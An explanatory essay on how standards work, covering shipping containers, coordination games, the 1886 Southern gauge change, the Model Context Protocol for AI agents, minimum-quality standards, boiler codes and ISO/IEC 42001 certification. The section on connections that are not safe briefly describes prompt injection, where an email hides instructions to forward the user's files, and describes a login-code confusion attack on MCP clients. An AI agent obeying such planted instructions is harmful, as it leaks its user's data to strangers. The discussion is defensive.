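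Uniform requirements came from the International Convention for Safe Containers, a treaty that governments adopted in 1972 and that took effect in 1977. An approved container carries a metal plate with the country of approval, the date of manufacture, an identification number, the maximum gross weight and the results of the strength tests. Each member country must treat another member's approval as equal to its own. Its inspectors normally check only that the plate is valid, unless they have significant evidence that the container is obviously dangerous.

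ISO's committees set the containers' dimensions, the industry adopted the TEU as a convention for counting them, and governments made the safety requirements binding. This division roughly reflects different incentives. Shipping lines had commercial reasons to agree on sizes, though negotiations still took most of the 1960s, while mutual acceptance of safety approvals needed a treaty.

### What the four purposes leave out

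The container also illustrates variety reduction, which is on the economists' list but not among the four purposes. Factories that make a few sizes in large numbers can make each one more cheaply. Swann points out that variety reduction may be a side effect of a standard rather than its aim, which is a fair reason to leave it out of a list of purposes. It also has disadvantages, such as when people with unusually shaped feet can't buy standard shoes that fit. Blind adds that fewer options encourage firms to improve products around the chosen technology, but discourage investment in radically different ones.

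Standards also spread know-how. A new firm can read in a standard what established firms took years to learn, and NIST expects AI standards to be especially helpful to organisations with fewer resources. In surveys that Swann reviews, many innovative firms said that standards gave them useful information, and many, often the same ones, said that regulations constrained them. However, according to Blind, the cost of finding and studying the relevant standards can eventually exceed the value of the information, and this affects small firms most.

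Finally, standards can give some firms an advantage over others. The most direct way is for a firm to own the standard. Blind (2009), in *Catalytic Functions of Standards*, warns that proprietary standards controlled by dominant firms can keep competing technologies out of the market. A less obvious way is to set a minimum higher than safety requires. Suppose a new test costs an established manufacturer £1 per unit, because it already owns the equipment, and costs a newcomer £3. The established firm may support the test despite the added cost, because the newcomer's costs rise by more. Swann describes this as a risk with quality, safety and environmental standards alike. It is hard to detect from outside the committee, because a firm that wants fewer competitors can make exactly the same proposal as one that wants safer products.

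## How do standards let separately built systems work together?

A connection between two systems can fail at several levels, and each level usually needs its own agreement.

### Four layers of agreement

Suppose a British laboratory sends the result of a patient's blood test to a hospital in the United States. At the physical layer, the cables and radio signals that carry it have to match. The hospital's computer then needs a message format that marks where the patient's name ends and the result begins.

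The third layer is shared meaning. British laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre. One millimole per litre equals about 18 milligrams per decilitre, so a fasting result of 7 is somewhat high in British units but would mean the patient was close to death in American units. The last layer is procedure. The laboratory and the hospital must agree on who may see the result and who must act on it.

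A physical mismatch is obvious because nothing arrives. A mismatch in meaning is more dangerous, since the message arrives intact and looks normal.

Different bodies often write the standards for different layers. A web page may reach a laptop over Wi-Fi, an IEEE standard, in messages that follow HTTP, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) use "technical interoperability" for connections between systems and distinguish it from regulatory interoperability. The hospital would have only technical interoperability if its computers could read the result but privacy law forbade the transfer.

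### The coordination game

In the simplest coordination problem, two firms each choose between an old data format and a better new one. The table shows their profits in millions of pounds, with firm A's first.

| | Firm B keeps the old format | Firm B adopts the new format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A keeps the old format | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Firm A adopts the new format | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither firm gains by switching alone. Both firms using the new format is an equilibrium, because a firm that switched back alone would fall from 5 to 1. Both using the old format is also an equilibrium, because a firm that switched alone would fall from 3 to 1. The firms can stay with the old format indefinitely, even when both know that the new one is better.

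Firm A's choice depends on what it expects firm B to do. If *p* is the chance that B adopts the new format, A expects 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from adopting it and 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, from staying with the old one. The two are equal when *p* is one third, so A should move if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same. (In a third equilibrium, each firm adopts the new format with a probability of exactly one third, but earns only about £2.33 million on average.) If converting costs £1 million, the threshold rises to a half. If it costs more than £2 million, the firms are better off keeping the old format, even if they could move together.

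A committee can help just by letting the firms talk and name a date, but its job is harder when each firm has designed one of the formats. Suppose agreement on either format pays its designer £5 million and the other firm £3 million. Both agreements are still equilibria, since £3 million is better than £1 million, but each firm now has a reason to hold out for its own design.

### Network effects and the QWERTY dispute

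A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. These effects can keep a worse standard in place, which economists call lock-in. Suppose 100 people use an old format, and each gains £1 for every other person on the same format. A new format is worth an extra £20 to each user. If all 100 moved, each would have £119 instead of £99, but the first person to move would have only £20 until others followed. A user gains by moving only after 40 others have moved.

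The most famous supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the layout arose because the type bars of early typewriters tended to jam. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

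Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly controlled and pointed out that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 experiment that Earle Strong ran for the US government. Ten typists practised on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day, and they needed more than 25 days to type as fast as they had on QWERTY. Typists who then practised further on QWERTY improved faster than those who continued with Dvorak.

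Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the keyboard itself. Later studies put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent at most, which may well be too small to justify retraining. Keeping a slightly worse standard isn't a mistake if the expense of switching outweighs the gain. But their evidence doesn't rule out lock-in in other cases, and David's broader point that early accidents can decide which standard wins would hold even if the two layouts were equally good.

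Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is probably a better example. According to Gross's *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2019), experts tend to prefer a wider gauge than the common 4 feet 8.5 inches for its speed, stability and capacity, though the best choice varies with operating conditions. The railways of the American South nevertheless had good reason to switch from a wider gauge to a narrower one, as they did in 1886.

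### The gauge change of 1886

By the early 1880s, almost all American railways outside the South used the common gauge, while most Southern track was 5 feet wide. At the border, workers lifted each car with a steam hoist and swapped the wheel assemblies underneath. One railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on these transfers in 1885, about a fifth of its net income. In 1884 they had cost three and a half times its net income.

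Few railways could eliminate the break in gauge alone. If a line at the border converted, the break would move to the other end of that line. If a line in the interior converted, its traffic would cross two breaks instead of one. Gross models this as a game with the same two equilibria as the table above, where either every railway converts or none does.

The Southern railways could coordinate through a cartel they already ran, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, whose main purpose was to keep prices up. In February 1886 its members committed to a date for changing their track gauge. Starting on 31 May, crews moved one rail three inches inwards on 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the common one for trains to run on both. The share of Southern track with a compatible gauge rose from 29 per cent in 1885 to 92 per cent in 1887.

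The cartel kept careful records of its members' traffic, and Gross uses them to measure the effect on 52 routes from Northern ports to Southern cities, with three years of data before the change and four after. The design combines three comparisons:

- traffic before and after the change;
- railways and steamships, because ships bypassed the breaks in gauge;
- short and long routes, because a break cost the same however far the goods travelled, and so mattered most on short journeys.

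The railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent on the shortest quarter of the routes and fell from 23 to 19 per cent on the longest quarter, though the fall could be due to chance. For the shortest route, about 500 miles, Gross's estimates imply that rail traffic rose by 50 per cent and steamship traffic fell by 30 per cent. The effect faded out at roughly 700 to 750 miles. Steamships are an imperfect comparison because the railways took some of their customers, but a second analysis based on market shares allows for this and gives similar results.

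Total traffic grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, so the railways seem to have taken business from ships without generating much new traffic. The cartel's published rates rose slightly on two of the 36 routes for which Gross has data and stayed the same on the rest.

The railways at the border gained the most. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville had risen 17 percentage points more than expected from the wider market. Gross finds a similar pattern for another border railway but not for those in the interior. Steamship companies lost traffic. Customers paid the same rates as before, but the journey no longer included the transfer, which must have been worth something to those who switched to rail.

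Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible but also kept most of the benefit from reaching customers. Competing railways would have had to pass their savings on to customers, so they could not have recovered the cost of converting. The evidence that customers saw little of the benefit is fairly direct, although the data end in 1890 and prices might have fallen later. The claim that the cartel made the conversion possible relies more on the model. Two railways outside the cartel had converted on their own in 1881 and 1885, and Gross accepts that the rest might have followed eventually.

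### Why AI agents need a common interface

If someone asks an ordinary chatbot to move a meeting, it can list the steps, but the user has to open the calendar and send the emails. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the user in this case as the model's hands. An agent carries out the steps itself, so it needs a way into the calendar and the email account.

Suppose there are 10 AI applications and 50 tools, such as calendars, databases and payment systems. If every application needs its own connector for every tool, developers must write 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. If they all use one protocol, each application and tool implements it once, which makes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. A fifty-first tool then requires one more implementation instead of ten more connectors.

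The real saving is smaller because few applications need all 50 tools and because coding agents have made connectors easier to write. But someone still has to keep each connector working and secure whenever the application or the tool changes.

### A tool call under the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a published set of rules for the messages between applications and tools. A program called a server offers the tools. The part of the AI application that talks to it is the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its example:

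1. The client sends the server a message named "tools/list".
2. The server replies with each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool, "get_weather", takes a city name or zip code.
3. The application gives this list to the language model along with the user's request. The model picks "get_weather" and fills in "New York".
4. The application shows the user the proposed call and offers a chance to refuse.
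5. The client sends a "tools/call" message with the tool's name and the input.
6. The server checks the input, looks up the weather and returns a short text: 72°F and partly cloudy.
7. The client passes the text to the model, which answers the user or calls another tool.

If the server needs more input, such as a username, it replies with a request for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. If the input is wrong, for example a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation that the model can use to try again.

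As in an IEEE standard, the verbs separate requirements from recommendations. Servers "must" validate their inputs, but step 4 is only something applications "should" do, so an application that never asks the user can still conform.

MCP mostly standardizes the message format and leaves much of the meaning to the tool's developer. The specification's first weather tool reports temperatures in Fahrenheit, while a second reports them in Celsius. A language model can usually work out the unit from the accompanying text, so it handles such differences better than the hospital's computer, but it can get the unit wrong.

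### The move to a foundation and the July 2026 version

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026.

The largest change in that version is that the protocol no longer has sessions. Previously, a client could begin with an introductory exchange and receive a session number, which tied the client to the machine that issued it. A company with many machines had to route each client back to the right one or share session records between them. Now every request carries all the information the server needs, so any machine can answer it. If a task has several steps, such as filling a shopping basket, the server gives the basket a number, and the model includes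 that number in each later call.

This broke existing software. The trade publication PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* describes the burden on advertising firms. In May, the project published a near-final text of what Model Context Protocol (2026) called the largest revision since launch, and gave developers ten weeks to test it. Small details can cause trouble. In the May announcement's sample message, a server that needs more information answers "inputRequired", while the final specification has "input_required", so a program that looks for one will miss the other. Under a new policy, at least twelve months must pass between the decision to retire a feature and its removal.

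Like the gauge change, the new version shows that a standard can be redesigned even after people are locked in to it, provided that someone can get everyone to switch together. Software also has an advantage over track because a program can support both versions for a while, so service doesn't have to stop during the change.

### Other protocols for agents

MCP connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" describing its skills, and other agents can send it tasks without seeing how it works inside. The IEEE has its own interface project, P3394, which the IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* lists as a "Standard for Large Language Model Agent Interface". Like the project on eight-bit numbers, it has to catch up with products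 that firms already use.

Other groups deal with agents' access to websites. The IETF's AI Preferences group is working on a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may train on their content, but not on a way to enforce that preference or identify the visitor. A second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on using cryptography to let automated visitors prove who they are. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, a community group is drafting WebMCP, which would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication between the IETF and the W3C than people might expect.

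When an agent acts for someone, the service it contacts needs information about who that person is and what they have allowed. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on this problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October it published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

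Under the principles described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Many agents now use their users' passwords, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent made a payment. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. The principles are not a protocol, but NIST plans to test them in demonstrations and publish a practice guide with worked examples.

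### Did AI need interoperability standards after all?

Roberts and Ziosi saw little demand for AI interoperability standards in 2025 because different companies' systems rarely had to work together. They wrote that AI "is not like a rail gauge". They noted a few exceptions, such as an ITU standard for integrating AI into telecommunications networks.

This is still a fair description of the models, since someone who uses one company's chatbot has little reason to connect it to another's. But it no longer describes agents, which are useful largely because they can work with other companies' products. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The project published this figure itself, and it overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Better evidence of demand is that Amazon, Google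 and Microsoft support the protocol in their own products, even though all three compete with Anthropic in some way.

Roberts and Ziosi's comparison is also right in one respect they don't discuss. A programmer can write an adapter between two agent protocols far more easily than a railway can move its rails, so several protocols may survive side by side, and choosing the wrong one matters less.

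### Shared flaws and one firm's influence

A mistake in a shared interface affects every application that uses it, and this has already happened with MCP. An agent often logs in to many services, and each login system sends back a temporary code that the agent's client exchanges for access. An attacker who runs one of these services may be able to confuse the client about where a code came from, so that it sends the attacker a code from a legitimate service. The attack is older than MCP, but the project says it is more common when one client deals with many servers, as in MCP. The July specification requires clients to check the name of the login system that sent the code, but it only recommends that login systems include their name, so the protection is incomplete for now.

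The usual reply is that developers would make similar mistakes in 500 private connectors, where nobody would be looking for them, while a flaw in a shared protocol needs only one correction to the text. This is mostly convincing for flaws that defenders find first, though every firm still has to update its software. It is weaker if an attacker finds the flaw first, because the same attack may work almost everywhere. Separate implementations help somewhat, since a programming error in the Python kit need not appear in the Go kit, but an error in the specification will probably appear in both.

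A second worry is that a protocol started by one firm may favour that firm. Anthropic knew MCP before anyone else did, and its products needed the fewest changes. Supporters can point to the foundation and to outside contributions, such as Amazon's extension for long-running tasks. The July rules also require the project to have a test for a new feature before the feature becomes final, so other firms can find out what counts as correct without copying Anthropic's software.

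These safeguards are real, but they don't show how much influence Anthropic retains, and the other companies' statements of support appear in the project's own announcement. Competitors may also adopt a protocol that suits its inventor slightly better, as the firm in the earlier example would accept £3 million over £1 million. The Southern railways likewise chose 4 feet 9 inches partly to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection to the north.

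### Why a working connection may not be a safe one

Interoperability alone doesn't make a system safe. An agent might read an email containing hidden instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent obeys, its request to the file server and the server's reply can both conform to the standard. A common interface may make the damage worse, because the same agent can also reach the calendar and the payment system.

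MCP's specification partly addresses this by requiring clients not to trust a server's description of its tools' behavior unless they trust the server, since a tool described as only reading files might delete them. But the main protection against a harmful call is the user's chance to refuse it, and people who see dozens of requests an hour tend to approve them without reading. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST gave a similar warning in August and listed overuse of human approval among the poor practices that agents could revive.

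Limits on access are more dependable because they don't require the model or the user to notice the attack. An agent that can read only one folder cannot forward files from the others, even if it follows an attacker's instructions in an email. MCP leaves it to the people who set up the agent to choose the right folder.

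## How do standards set a minimum, and does the minimum hold?

A plug can fit its socket and still catch fire, so standards also set a baseline, the minimum that everyone who claims to meet the standard must reach. Baselines matter most when buyers can't judge quality for themselves, or when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer.

### How bad products drive out good ones

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof explained how hidden quality can destroy a market. His main example is used cars. The owner knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car), but the buyer doesn't. All cars therefore sell at the same price, which benefits the owners of lemons and gives the owners of good cars a reason to keep theirs.

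Akerlof's model is easy to follow in pounds. Suppose that cars are worth anything from nothing to £2,000 to their present owners, spread evenly, and that every car is worth half as much again to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, every car would change hands, at an average gain of £500. But buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer:

- At a price of £2,000, every owner would sell. The average car is worth £1,000 to its owner and £1,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay £2,000.
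- At £1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw. The average car still on offer is worth £750 to its owner and £1,125 to a buyer.
- At £1,125, more owners withdraw, and the average car is worth only about £844 to a buyer.

At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer. So no cars sell, even though a buyer would value each car more than its owner does.

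Akerlof chose cars as a clear example rather than a realistic one. Real buyers hire mechanics and ask for warranties, and sellers have reputations to protect. But Shapiro shows that reputation has a cost, because good products must sell for more than they cost to make. Otherwise a firm with a good name would gain by cutting quality before its customers noticed. Reputation also works poorly when defects are rare or slow to appear, as with a crack inside a boiler or an AI model that fails only on unusual requests.

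### What a minimum repairs and what it costs

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Leland examined minimum standards as a remedy and found that they make people better off in some markets but not all. Akerlof's cars can illustrate both results. Suppose an inspector bars every car worth less than a certain amount to its owner, and buyers can afford to bid the price up to what the average remaining car is worth to them.

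| Minimum value | Cars that sell | Price | Gain, averaged over all cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | None | £0 |
| £400 | Those worth £400 to £1,200 | £1,200 | £160 |
| £667 | Those worth £667 to £2,000 | £2,000 | £444 |
| £1,000 | Those worth £1,000 to £2,000 | £2,250 | £375 |
| £1,500 | Those worth £1,500 to £2,000 | £2,625 | £219 |

A minimum of £667 recovers most of the possible £500. Barring the worst cars raises the average, so buyers offer more, and the owners of good cars return to the market. At that point all the good cars are on sale, so a higher minimum would only bar cars that somebody would have liked to buy. Shapiro likewise finds that even the best minimum generally excludes some products that some customers want.

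The table also suggests why it matters who sets the minimum. The owner of a car worth £1,800 receives £2,000 under the £667 rule but £2,625 under the £1,500 rule. If the owners of the best cars wrote the rule, they would set the minimum well above the best level overall. Leland's own, more general model also implies that an industry setting its own minimum will probably set it too high. The more common worry is that industry committees write weak standards. That can happen too, because an industry may prefer a lax rule if every firm would have to pay to meet a strict one.

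Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that lemons problems generally arise when buyers can't see quality, but argued that they don't by themselves justify a minimum. Several of Leland's results fail under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, including his finding that markets generally supply too little quality. A voluntary certificate may also do better than a ban, which Leland himself acknowledged, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. A certificate tells buyers which cars passed the inspection, and someone who wants a cheap car can still take a chance on one that didn't.

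Jonathan Berk, a finance professor, is more sceptical. In an account of his research from Stanford GSB (2018), he argues that prices already reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan, so forcing charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices. In his model, even telling consumers which practitioners are good leaves consumers worse off, because good practitioners are scarce and can then charge more. This seems plausible for financial advisers but much less so for boilers, because a lower price can't compensate someone killed by a faulty boiler.

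The best evidence on excluded entrants comes from childcare. Hotz and Xiao, in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011), found that stricter US rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and improved quality mainly in richer ones. For AI, even reading the standards costs money. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), a chapter from a US government report on AI accountability, put the price of the ISO, IEC and IEEE standards its commenters cited at more than $1,700. That is trivial for a large developer but could discourage a researcher or a small charity from taking part.

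### When the buyer isn't the one at risk

Besides hidden quality, the other reason for a minimum is that a poor product can harm people other than its buyer. Suppose a factory owner can pay £100 extra for a boiler whose chance of exploding during its lifetime is 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent. An explosion would cost the owner £4,000 and everyone else £20,000. The safer boiler would save the owner only £40 on average, so the owner buys the cheaper one. But counting the savings to everyone, including the owner, the safer boiler would save £240 on average, well above the extra £100.

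A compulsory minimum helps here, but better information doesn't, because the owner already knows the odds. Making the owner pay for everyone's losses would also work, but only if the owner could afford them. This is a serious limitation for advanced AI systems, because the worst accidents people worry about could cost more than any developer is worth.

### The boiler code

*The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, when inspections and consistent operating guidelines were almost unknown. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, uses figures from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company and gives 170 explosions for the same year, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. Woodworking mills had the most explosions,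 with 47.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* records 58 deaths and 117 injuries. Massachusetts appointed a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908, and other states followed with their own. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published its boiler code in 1915. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law.

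The code turned safety into arithmetic. For a cylindrical boiler shell, the highest permitted pressure was

*P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*),

where *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate, *E* the strength of the seam as a fraction of the solid plate, *R* the inside radius and *F* a factor of safety, which the code set at 5 for new boilers. Take steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a half-inch plate, a seam 80 per cent as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches. The shell should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, and the code allowed 147. The factor of 5 left room for weak steel, poor workmanship and rust.

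Raw counts are a misleading measure of whether the code worked. The National Board, an association of the state and provincial officials who enforce boiler rules, recorded 2,087 boiler and pressure-vessel incidents in North America in 1996, down from 2,612 in 1995. The 1996 figure is about twelve times the number of explosions in 1880, but the two aren't comparable because "incidents" include failures that hurt nobody and destroyed nothing.

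Deaths are a better comparison. The National Board counted 127 deaths in the ten years to 2001, less than half the American total for 1880 alone, though the US population had grown more than fivefold since 1880. The Board blamed most of those deaths on human error and poor maintenance, which a code for building boilers can't prevent.

The improvement is real and very large, but the code was not its only cause. Steel became more uniform, and welded seams replaced riveted ones. Automatic controls took over some of the monitoring of water levels, and many factories scrapped their boilers when they switched to electric motors. Insurers were inspecting boilers long before 1915. Enforcement also changed. The National Board began work in 1919, and its first secretary summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Comparing states that adopted the code early with those that adopted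 it late would give better evidence of the code's effect than the national trend does. It seems likely that the code and the inspectors together made a large difference and that neither would have achieved much alone.

The code doesn't seem to have ruined the firms that feared it. In California, manufacturers worried that eastern competitors would take over the market. According to slides from the California Department of Industrial Relations, the state's largest boiler maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, at 30 per cent lower cost. This is only one firm, and the First World War increased demand for heavy machinery. But a minimum can lower costs if it lets a factory build one design instead of several.

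Nancy Leveson's essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) points out that engineers built high-pressure boilers for decades before they understood why the boilers exploded. By 1914 they knew how a steel plate fails and could calculate a safe thickness. This gave ASME an advantage over AI committees, because nobody has a comparable formula for a language model.

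### Product, test and organisation

A committee can set minimum requirements for a product, for a test the product must pass, and for the manufacturer, and the boiler code came to use all three. The formula for the shell applies to the product. The 1914 code also required the maker to test the finished boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the permitted maximum. A firm can now use ASME's stamp only if it has a quality-control system that ASME has reviewed.

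Design rules, tests and quality-control systems can each fail in a different way. A rule about the thickness of a boiler's plates doesn't protect against a failure the committee didn't foresee. A test catches only the faults it can provoke, and a manufacturer who knows the test can design the product to pass it. A good quality-control system makes a firm more likely to find and correct faults, but the next boiler could still be defective.

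For a chatbot, a product minimum might require it to refuse 99.9 per cent of requests for help with a certain crime. A test minimum might require at least 1,000 attempts by people trained to get round its safeguards. An organisational minimum might require the developer to name someone who can delay a release. AI standards have mainly covered organisations, partly because requirements for an organisation can still be used when the model changes. In a column for the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, Ashley Casovan points out that standards also exist for the people who do the work, such as the IAPP's own professional certification.

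### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A firm that sells a chatbot for answering patients' questions would have to do roughly the following:

1. Define which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers.
2. Have its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it.
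3. Set criteria for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable risks, and assess its risks against them.
4. Assess how the chatbot could affect individuals, groups and society, for example if it tells a patient with chest pain to rest.
5. Choose measures to reduce the risks, compare them with the 38 controls listed in an annex, and justify any control it leaves out.
6. Carry out the plan with competent staff, and keep records.
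7. Audit itself, report the results to senior managers, and correct what went wrong.

The controls cover matters such as data quality, testing before release, information for users and dealings with suppliers. Most require the firm to have a process but don't specify what it must achieve. For instance, the firm has to define how it tests the chatbot, but the standard doesn't set a maximum number of wrong answers.

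One advantage of this approach is that the same document can apply to a hospital, a bank and the developer of a large language model. It also deals with a common cause of accidents, where somebody notices a problem but nobody has the job of acting on it. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten practices for organisations whose AI systems cause incidents during training or evaluation. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes the practices as voluntary.

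### What a certificate shows

To certify a firm, an outside auditor typically reviews its documents, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. The certificate is evidence that the firm had the required processes when the auditor looked, and that the sampled records showed people following them. A firm can certify one division and leave out another, so it helps to check the certificate's scope.

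The quality of the audit matters too. In *Repurposing the Wheel*, Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) drew lessons for AI from standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, building and medical devices. They recommended that the US government study which organisations could accredit certifiers, so that different certifiers would apply the same AI standard in the same way. In 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers. It should make audits more consistent, though it can't supply experienced auditors.

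A certificate shows very little about a model. Suppose one developer decides that its model may give dangerous chemical instructions in up to 1 in 500 attempts, measures a rate of 1 in 1,000 and records this correctly. A second developer sets its limit at 1 in a million, measures 1 in 500,000 and does nothing about it. The first developer has met its own criteria. An auditor would fault the second for not acting when its model exceeded the limit, although that model is 500 times less likely to give the instructions. A good auditor might question the first developer's limit, particularly if it conflicts with the law or the developer's own policy, but the standard doesn't supply a better one.

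Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A customer can reasonably infer that the company has documented procedures for managing AI risk and that an outsider has examined them. To learn how the company's model, Claude, behaves, the customer needs test results, such as benchmark scores.

### Do certified firms perform better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects, but researchers have examined two older management-system standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment.

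Levine and Toffel, in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among companies that survived, sales and employment grew roughly a tenth more at adopters, and average earnings also rose faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

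Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001 certification using US Clean Air Act records. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) compared more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) covered more than 3,700 facilities and found that certification improved compliance with the law. Both analyses accounted for the facilities' past records and tried to model the decision to seek certification.

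These results are encouraging, but selection makes them hard to interpret. Suppose well-managed firms grow by 8 per cent a year and the rest by 2 per cent, and that certification has no effect. If 60 per cent of certified firms were already well managed, compared with 20 per cent of uncertified ones, certified firms will grow by 5.6 per cent on average and the others by 3.2 per cent, a difference that could be mistaken for an effect of certification.

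Matching reduces this bias only for things the researcher can measure, such as size and industry, and not for things like managers' ambition. A firm that expects to close next year is also unlikely to pay for certification, which could explain part of the difference in survival. Potoski and Prakash's method deals with hidden differences more directly, but it needs a factor that affects pollution only by affecting whether a facility joins, and such factors are hard to find. Selection can also make certification look worse than it is in a simple comparison, if customers demand certificates mainly from suppliers they distrust.

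Faster growth also doesn't prove that a certified factory has improved. Terlaak and King, in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), followed American factories over 11 years and found that certified ones grew faster, especially where buyers had difficulty learning about suppliers. Akerlof's model would predict this if the certificate reassures buyers, even if the factories hadn't improved.

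Some firms certify without changing much. *Corporate Greening through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007), based on interviews at nine certified Canadian organisations, found that the management system produced a lot of documents but often had little to do with daily work. Nine cases can't show how common this is. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006), a survey of 172 certified firms in China, gives better evidence on the causes. It found that firms put their standard into practice more seriously when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish failure.

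An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids the selection problem, though it concerned pollution limits rather than a management standard. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less. Firms seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also choose and pay their certifiers, so the Gujarat reforms are probably worth trying for AI.

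### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even an honest auditor needs a limit to check against. NTIA explains that a standard may describe how to measure a risk without setting a threshold for unacceptable risk. The method can remain useful after any particular threshold is out of date, but the public can't assume that a firm which complies has reduced its risks to an acceptable level. NTIA concludes that separate legal or regulatory requirements must set the limits and compel firms to meet them.

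Committees have a good reason to avoid setting limits, because the choice isn't purely technical. One organisation told NTIA that a standard for auditing bias might have to state how much a system's performance may vary by race or gender. Engineers can measure the variation, but they have no special authority to decide how much people should tolerate. ASME's committee set a limit when it chose a factor of safety of 5, and in doing so it also weighed lives against the price of steel. The states then adopted that number as law, so elected politicians had at least accepted the tradeoff.

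Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that every AI standard should state what the provider regards as an acceptable level of risk. Zero risk isn't achievable. Even a model that is right 99.999 per cent of the time will make about 100 mistakes a day if it gives ten million answers a day. Yoo quotes Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which wants regulators to compare AI with what would happen without it. They would compare a self-driving car with a competent, licensed human driver, and a diagnostic tool with a doctor working without it.

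This is clearly right for such cases. If human drivers caused ten deaths per billion kilometres and a self-driving system caused six, a rule requiring zero deaths would lead to four more deaths for every billion kilometres that people continued to drive themselves.

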